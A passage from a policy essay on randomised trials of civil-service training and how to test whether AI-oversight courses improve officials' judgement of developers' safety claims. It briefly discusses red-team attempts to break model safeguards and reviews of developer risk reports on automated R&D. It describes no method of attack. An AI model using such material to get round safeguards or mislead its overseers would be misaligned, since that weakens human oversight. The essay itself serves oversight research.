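Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) reported what officials did in their jobs, which the results above don't show, in conference slides with the same title as the paper. According to the slides, 190 of 213 officials took part. A year after the course, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for a policy backed by randomised evidence, and the amount they recommended tripled. Their recommendations didn't change on policies for which they had received no such evidence.

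### How far to trust the Pakistani results

The budget finding is the most important one for governments, but it is among the harder ones to check. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered the experiment publicly in December 2022, fourteen months after the training had ended. They named deworming as the policy that should gain funding, and school and orphanage renovations as the policies that shouldn't. A month later, the slides listed data collection and analysis as complete. The researchers may have made these choices before seeing any results, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

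The sample was also small. Mehmood and colleagues write that it could detect effects as small as 0.23 standard deviations, which looks optimistic. For two groups of 95, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect gives a minimum of 2.8 × √(1/95 + 1/95), or about 0.41. Detecting 0.23 would have required background data that predicted about two-thirds of the variation in the outcome. The effects on exam results are larger than both figures. The effect on whether officials would run a trial before launching a policy was 0.33 to 0.44, which is close to 0.41, and small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

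The course worked about equally well for officials with high and low marks in mathematics. This would be encouraging for governments that rely on generalists, but each half of the sample had fewer than 100 people, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference.

Officials also only said what they would pay, and after months spent on a book in praise of randomised trials, they would know which answer sounds well informed. This problem is less likely to affect the exam marks and budget recommendations.

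A more basic limitation is that the trial rewarded officials for trusting a randomised study rather than examining it. The summary they read mistakenly credited deworming with up to three additional years of schooling. In the Kenyan study behind it, by Hamory and colleagues, the two to three additional years were years of deworming. The summary also gave no margins of error. The benefits of deworming are also disputed. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, has pooled trials of programmes that treat every child in an area and found little or no benefit for average school performance.

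An official with strong technical judgement might have asked what other trials had found before changing her mind. The trial's measure would have shown the course failing to make her more responsive to evidence.

The second Pakistani experiment comes closer to testing whether officials can tell good evidence from bad. Chen and colleagues planned to train 300 tax officers, and Mehmood and colleagues report that 230 took part, 115 of them in the econometrics group. Half the officers, chosen by a second lottery, read a page about a randomised study which found that reminder letters raise tax payments. The others read a page about a study that showed only a correlation between letters and payments. If the training improved judgement, trained officers should have sent more letters after reading about the randomised study but not after reading about the correlation.

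The researchers also planned to measure how much tax each officer's district collected, which would reach the fourth level. In January 2023 they had the data but hadn't finished the analysis, and no results seem to have appeared since. In June 2026 Mehmood's website didn't list the econometrics paper among his publications or the papers he was revising for journals. J-PAL's *Teaching the Tax Man* describes a pilot in Tanzania with a similar aim, in which researchers will vary the modules that new tax officials study and link their classroom performance to the tax they later collect.

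### Giving officials the findings without a course

Officials may need information more than they need training. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort and three colleagues tested this in Brazil with the national confederation of municipalities. In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, could pay to learn the findings of rigorous studies. They were willing to pay, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. They valued large studies more than small ones, but didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

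In the second experiment, which involved 1,818 mayors, researchers told a randomly chosen group about research on tax reminder letters, the same policy that the Pakistani tax officers later read about. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. The result is stronger evidence than a stated preference because it measures a change in policy, and the intervention took far less time than the Pakistani course.

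These results seem to conflict with those from Pakistan, where officials without training in econometrics mostly ignored a randomised study. The Pakistani officials had just heard the researchers recommend the other policy, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds. The Brazilian mayors learned about a cheap policy they could adopt without giving anything up. Information is probably enough when a finding is simple and points to an obvious action, and training probably helps more when officials have to weigh conflicting advice.

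Giving officials more information doesn't ensure that they interpret it well. Vivalt and Coville studied several hundred policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They gave participants new results and compared how much they changed their estimates with how much the evidence justified. Participants responded more to good news than to bad news and paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

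Both mistakes would harm AI oversight. Suppose testers try 20 times to break a model's safeguards and fail every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 14%. If all 300 of 300 attempts failed, it could be no higher than about 1%. An official who reads only that every attack failed would treat these two results as equal, especially if that official hoped to approve the model.

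A better layout can correct some of these mistakes without a course. In a 2024 paper, Toma and Bell asked American federal officials how much various programmes were worth. The officials' valuations rose far too little as programmes helped more people. The officials became more sensitive to the numbers when the researchers showed two programmes side by side or converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person helped. Similarly, a briefing on a model evaluation could always give the number of attempts and an older model's score next to the headline result.

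### Training that changes what people do

Azulai, Rasul, Rogger and Williams worked with the Ghanaian civil service's training centre to evaluate a course that encouraged officials to look for ways to improve how their organisations worked and act on them. The researchers randomised who received the training, and tested one version for individuals and another for whole teams. The individual version improved organisational culture and performance 6 to 18 months later, while the team version had weaker effects.

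The effect lasted long enough to matter even in services where people move every year or two. The results also give reason to doubt that a secretary and her staff would learn best together. However, the Ghanaian course taught officials to take initiative, which most of them could do with the knowledge they already had, whereas an official questioning a developer also needs to know what to ask.

Researchers can measure behaviour in ways that are hard to fake. In *Altruism in governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) taught junior Pakistani officials why empathy is useful. The officials' blood donations doubled, but only when a blood bank asked for their exact blood type. An official who only wanted to look generous could have given blood at any time, so the pattern suggests that the officials were thinking about whether someone needed their blood.

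### An hour of training in forecasting

Officials who oversee AI often have to judge how likely an event is, such as another company releasing a similar model within six months. Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a short course in such judgements during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date. A randomly chosen group first took a training module lasting less than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before and to combine different people's estimates.

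Trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones, as measured by the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The score penalises overconfidence, which can count as a success in a satisfaction survey. An official who was 60% sure and right 60% of the time before her course, then 80% sure and right 65% of the time after it, would get a worse score.

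| Official | How sure | How often right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| After the course | 80% | 65% | 0.25 |
| After a course that kept her confidence in line | 65% | 65% | 0.23 |

She is right more often after the course, but her score is worse. If she had been only 65% sure, her score would have improved by about 5%, slightly less than the smallest gain Chang and colleagues found. The module's gains were therefore modest, but very good for under an hour of training.

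The volunteers weren't officials and had chosen to forecast in their spare time, so most civil servants would probably be less keen. But Chang and colleagues thought longer training could achieve more. Forecasters who practised more also improved, apart from any effect of the training, so a government would gain most from a course followed by regular, scored forecasts.

### Trials of training about AI

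Mehmood, Naseer and Chen have also tested training about AI itself. Their registered design, *Training Policymakers in AI* (2021), was for 300 Pakistani officials. One group would hear about the benefits of AI for policy, another would hear about its harms, and a third would get no training. The workshops were planned for two days in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) report in *AI Education as State Capacity* that the AI workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and raised the funding they allocated to digitisation. The researchers also randomly assigned material campaigning for fairness in AI, which lowered both. Citizens' online ratings of officials' efforts rose after the AI training, especially for land disputes, and fell after the fairness material.

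The trial went further than most evaluations by measuring real funding and public opinion. It shows that officials adopted their teachers' emphasis, which gives governments a reason to care who writes their courses. It does not show that either group made better decisions, because there is no correct amount to spend on digitisation.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest recent trial. The researchers built an AI assistant, JudgeGPT, for Pakistan's trial courts and assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first group got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. The training in how to use the assistant consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive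 backlogs*.

Judges who received the targeted training used the assistant about four times as much as judges who had the assistant but took only the general course. Districts with a larger share of judges with the targeted training also resolved more cases. The researchers estimate that a district with a typical share resolved an extra 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the judges didn't gain speed by making worse decisions, although people can have other reasons not to appeal.

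In the chat logs, trained judges used JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text, where they could easily check the answer, and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot. The course seems to have taught them when not to rely on a model. Officials who oversee AI need similar judgement about developers' claims, though they usually can't check those claims against a document they already have.

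Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma (2026) ran a field experiment at the World Bank on how research about the effects of generative AI spreads among staff. Shaukat and Stegmann describe a design that covered about 6,250 employees and varied the sender's rank and the credibility of the evidence. The experiment bears on whether trained officials can pass on what they learned to colleagues who didn't take the course.

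None of these trials had participants assess a frontier developer's safety claim, commission a model evaluation or advise on a release. No published trial of any other course seems to have done so.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The most useful idea in the Pakistani course is to ask what would have happened otherwise. Economists studying deworming ask how much the treated group would have earned without it. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials needed to ask what an attacker could have done without that model. A generalist can learn to ask this question in any field, and it will stay useful as new models come out.

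Facts about AI go out of date faster than the advice in *Mastering 'Metrics*, which came out in 2014 and was still sound when the Pakistani officials read it in 2020. The officials chose between deworming and computer labs six months after getting the book. At the rate the UK AI Security Institute found in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete would more than double in that time. A course should therefore spend most of its time on questions that will stay useful. Testing institutes could supply the facts later in short briefings, more like what the Brazilian mayors received.

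Scarce feedback is harder to make up for. In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people develop reliable intuition only when a field has regular patterns and they get plenty of practice and feedback. Forecasters find out within months whether they were right, but an official who accepts a safety claim may never find out. If a developer puts the annual risk of a serious incident at 1% and the true risk is 5%, there is still a 95% chance that a year will pass without one. If the official delays the model instead, nobody learns whether it would have caused an incident in that time.

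Officials could practise forecasting on questions about AI that will be answered within months, such as when an open-weight model will match a closed one on a particular test, or whether a second laboratory will reproduce a developer's result. This would also show whether they are overconfident. But an official can be good at predicting test scores and still be poor at judging how much harm a model could do, so the practice would help with only part of the job.

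In most of these trials, officials received findings from researchers who had no product to sell, whereas overseers of frontier AI get much of their evidence from the developer. The trials offer some support for teaching officials to interpret evidence, but they didn't test whether a course helps officials notice omissions.

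## How to test whether AI training improves oversight decisions

A government could run the missing test on its next course. It would first have to define a good oversight decision, because judging decisions by their outcomes would take too long. Suppose training halves the chance that a release leads to a serious incident, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 2,300 releases handled by trained officials and another 2,300 handled by untrained officials. At forty important releases a year, that would take more than a century.

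Outcomes also depend on luck. A careful official may accept a 1% risk and see the incident happen, while a careless one may approve a worse model and no incident follows. A fair test therefore has to grade an official's advice on what she could have known when she wrote it.

Experts could do the grading, but they disagree with each other. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a trial in King County, which includes Seattle, in which pairs of food inspectors visited restaurants together. Although they saw the same conditions, they disagreed 60% of the time about which violations to record. Ho notes elsewhere that in nuclear safety, the share of violations detected can vary from under 10% to over 60% depending on the inspector. Overseers of frontier AI will probably disagree more than food inspectors, because they have nothing comparable to the inspectors' model code of nearly 800 pages.

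### Case files with a known flaw

In a scored case exercise, officials read a file and write short advice. Examiners mark the advice against a list they drew up beforehand. Real system cards and risk reports make good case files if an independent reviewer later corrected the developer, because the examiners then don't have to invent the right answer.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 would work well in such a test. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and the company wrote that none of them believed the model met its threshold for concern. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined the survey in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer staff could choose was a chance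 below 50%, so people who thought the chance was 1% and people who thought it was 49% would have given the same answer. Five people at first chose a different answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, and one never directly answered the question.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. The best answer for an official is therefore that the company's conclusion is probably right, but its survey doesn't prove it.

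Anthropic gave METR the survey questions privately, so the public couldn't see them. Examiners could likewise give the questionnaire only to officials who ask for it. This would test whether officials know when they need more evidence, which an ordinary exam can't easily do.

Some claims in the files should be sound, or an official who objects to everything will get the highest score. METR rated five of the report's main claims and found no significant problem with the reasoning behind two of them. Examiners could award a point for each flaw an official finds and deduct one for each sound claim she rejects.

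Anthropic's August 2026 report would make a harder case file. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A good official would ask how far below two the estimate was and how uncertain it was.

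For this file, examiners should reward the questions an official asks. It would be unfair to mark officials on whether they reached METR's verdict. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Brinsa, METR's benchmark-based estimate of the speed-up also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed difficulty of the tasks.

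### Scoring probabilities

Advice on frontier AI often contains a probability, even when the official writes "unlikely" instead of a number. An official is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Examiners can check this with short-term forecasts.

The Brier score from the forecasting tournaments would work here too. This invented example averages the squared gaps for five questions.

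| Question | Her forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an open-weight model match a named closed model on a cyber test by June? | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Will a second laboratory reproduce the developer's result? | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Will testers break the new safeguard within a week? | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Will the developer delay its next release? | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Will the developer report a serious incident this quarter? | 10% | No | 0.01 |

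The gaps add up to 0.59, so her score is 0.59 ÷ 5, or about 0.12. That is much better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time. But one question accounts for more than half of the total, so five questions are far too few to judge her by, and a trial would need dozens.

An official can also score well without knowing which claims are likely to fail. Suppose one in ten of developers' claims fails an outside check. An official who gives every claim a 10% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, but her forecasts don't show which claims to investigate. Examiners should compare each official's score with the score from always forecasting the average failure rate.

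### Agreement and expert review

Examiners can also measure how closely officials agree, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. In a noise audit, several people judge the same case separately, and an analyst calculates how far apart their judgements are. Collins explains that the usual score is the difference between two judgements divided by their average. If one official recommends delaying a model by 20 days and another by 40, the score is 20 divided by 30, or 67%.

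Managers tend to underestimate the noise in their staff's judgments. Executives at an insurance company expected differences of about 10%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, but an audit found median differences of 55% in one group of staff and 43% in another. A ministry that has never run an audit may be just as overconfident about its officials' consistency.

How officials differ also matters. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), written for cancer doctors, distinguishes level noise, where one person is consistently stricter than another, from pattern noise, where people react differently to particular cases. Total noise is the square root of the sum of their squares. If level noise is 3 and pattern noise is 4, the total is 5, and making everyone equally strict would reduce it only to 4. Officials who had discussed real cases together would probably reduce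 total noise more than those who had only received a common risk scale.

More agreement among officials is an improvement only if their scores on the case files rise too. If a developer taught every official to trust the same weak benchmark, officials would agree more often but also make more mistakes.

Blind review of past advice is the test closest to officials' real work. Experts read advice that officials wrote on the job, with names, dates and outcomes removed. Hiding the outcome matters because people who know that a model caused an incident will think the warning signs were obvious. Experts may well be willing to help. In *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, a three-year field experiment, 336 prominent scientists agreed to comment on American patent applications. Many reviewers of advice on frontier AI would also need security clearance.

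Reviewers are also inconsistent. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that experts differed widely in how they rated published research, and that these differences were much larger than any bias linked to gender or affiliation. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, found that people who grade reviews are inconsistent too, and are swayed by irrelevant factors. A word limit would at least stop officials from impressing graders with length. Each grader should also mark equal numbers of answers from trained and untrained officials, so that a harsh grader lowers both groups' scores alike.

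Adding graders does little to reduce bias unless they think differently. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates the effect of averaging marks from twelve evaluators trained so similarly that their biases correlate at 0.9. Random noise falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but bias falls only about as much as it would with 1.1 independent evaluators. The panel therefore looks reliable but is nearly as biased as any one member. Three graders, one each from a testing institute, a university and a financial regulator, would probably be better than twelve from the institute that wrote the course.

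### A trial step by step

Training is easiest to test when a course has more applicants than places, as Britain's AI Accelerator has had. The organisers have to turn some people away anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose. It also makes the officials who get places comparable with those who don't, because keen or talented applicants are no more likely than others to be picked.

| Stage | Officials who win a place | Officials who don't |
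|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | Case file A | Case file A |
| Next few weeks | AI oversight course | Normal work |
| Just after the course | Case file B | Case file B |
| Six months later | Case file C | Case file C |
| After that | No further training | AI oversight course |

Everyone writes advice on file A before learning who has won, so disappointment can't affect their answers. The graders never learn which group an official belongs to. The six-month test matters most, because officials may remember a lesson for a week and then go back to old habits.

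The researchers should publish their plan before the lottery, including the main measure and the smallest effect they expect to be able to detect. Mehmood and colleagues left the effect size blank when they registered their experiments in Pakistan. The researchers should also keep everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to. If they dropped trainees who missed half the classes, they would be comparing the more diligent trainees with everyone in the other group. Officials who have moved to a new job should still do file C, or the results will describe only those who stayed.

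Ho's trial in King County shows that a regulator can test training on its own staff. The health department randomly chose half its food inspectors to spend one day a week, for 16 weeks, inspecting with a colleague. The two scored each visit separately and then discussed their differences, and the department used the disagreements to decide what to teach. The researchers then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups had carried out alone. Inspectors in the programme recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the comparison group. Recording more violations isn't always an improvement, but Ho reports that the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to record any, so the group became more consistent. The county later extended the programme to the comparison group.

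AI officials could copy the method directly. Two of them would read the same system card, write separate advice and compare it once a week. This would require little besides their time, and trainers could draw topics from the disagreements.

### How many officials the trial needs

The figures in this part are illustrative. Suppose a worthwhile course raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average official to about the 66th percentile. The government wants an 80% chance of detecting such a gain and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when the course does nothing. The usual formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.4², or 98 officials in each group.

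Trials of small courses can reliably detect only large gains. With twenty trainees, the size of Imperial's 2025 fellowship, and twenty controls, the same formula gives a minimum detectable gain of 2.8 × √(2/20), or about 0.89 standard deviations. That would lift an average official to about the 81st percentile, which would be a large effect for any course. A trial of that size would usually miss a useful gain of 0.4, and the organisers might wrongly conclude that the course had failed.

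If the government assigns whole teams to the course instead of individuals, the test needs more people, because colleagues tend to give similar answers. For teams of five with a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' answers, it needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many people.

| Design | Gain it can detect | Officials per group |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.4 | 98 |
| Teams of five | 0.4 | 138 |
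| Individuals, if a fifth drop out by six months | 0.4 | 123 |
| Individuals, if file A predicts later scores well (correlation of 0.6) | 0.4 | 63 |
| Individuals, with a 0.5% risk of a false alarm | 0.4 | 167 |
| Small course | 0.89 | 20 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the 0.5% risk for new causal claims. Its guidelines cover trials that give people access to AI, not trials of training, and a 5% risk seems reasonable for deciding whether to keep a cheap course. Researchers run trials larger than any in the table. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalised AI stories make distant policy risks feel closer, aimed for 300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.23.

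With 98 officials in each group, the trial would need about four cohorts the size of the Accelerator's. The UK AI Security Institute's course has already trained more than 400 civil servants, so assigning its early places by lottery could have answered the question by now. The testing would take under 1,600 hours of staff time, only about one official's working year, if 196 officials spent two hours on each of three files and two graders spent twenty minutes each on every answer.

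Singapore may not have 196 officials who deal with frontier developers, and even India might struggle to find that many. The four governments could instead share case files and graders, with each country providing 25 trainees and 25 controls, for a total of 200. They would have to leave out questions about national law, but could keep those that have the same answer in every country, such as whether a survey is flawed. The pooled result would show whether such training works on average, but not whether it works better in one country than in another.

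### How the test could mislead

Trainers may tailor their lessons to the test cases. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) is an extreme example. Participants took a three-minute lesson on five principles for dealing with AI threats, then answered 18 questions built around the same principles. A gain on such a test may mean only that people remember the lesson. In the oversight trial, people who have no part in the teaching should write the case files and keep them secret until the day of the test. At least one file should cover a subject the course leaves out, such as a biology test if the lessons were about cyberattacks.

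Managers could make this worse by using the scores for promotion. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that inspectors in King County recorded fewer critical violations after the county began displaying ratings at restaurants, apparently because each violation now had public consequences. The researchers noticed because they had also sent independent inspectors, who gave the restaurants no report. A government that wants honest scores should keep them out of officials' personnel files.

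Answers also go out of date. An examiner who wrote in January that no open-weight model could carry out a certain attack may be wrong by July, and might then mark down the best-informed officials. A second expert should check the answers just before each test, and most marks should go to reasoning that doesn't depend on the latest model. File C can be harder than file B without spoiling the trial, since both groups read it, but evaluators shouldn't then treat a fall in scores from B to C as forgetting.

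Officials may also look up the answers, since METR's reviews are public and a chatbot with web access could find one in seconds. To make this harder, examiners can disguise the company and change the figures, or use an unpublished correction. Banning AI completely would be unrealistic because officials use it in their jobs. A sensible compromise is to have them work on one file without AI and another with an AI tool that both groups share.

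Controls may learn from colleagues who took the course, which is good for the government but makes the course look less effective. If controls pick up a fifth of what the trainees learn, a true gain of 0.4 will look like 0.32, and the trial will need more than 150 officials in each group. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals reduces this problem. On the assumptions above, it also needs fewer officials once controls pick up more than about 15% of the gain. The researchers should also ask the controls at six months what they have heard about the course.

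Finally, ministers may ignore good answers, or officials may not give them. In a survey experiment at a large British public body, junior staff, but not senior staff, were more likely to give advice that contradicted the evidence when they knew what politicians wanted. The examiners could test for this by adding a sentence to a random half of the files saying that the minister hopes to welcome the model. If trained officials find the flaw in both versions but mention it less often when they know the minister's wishes, more technical teaching won't help much.

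The government would have to follow real cases to learn what ministers do with the advice. It could keep a confidential record of each official's advice, the minister's decision and the minister's reason for any difference, and let outside reviewers read a sample every year. Some ministers won't welcome this. Ho and Elias found that people who had championed the restaurant ratings wanted studies to show that the ratings worked. After 18 months, the researchers had found no appreciable effect on food poisoning, but they thought the county was unlikely to drop the ratings. Before the lottery, a government should agree to publish the result and decide what result would make it change or end the course.
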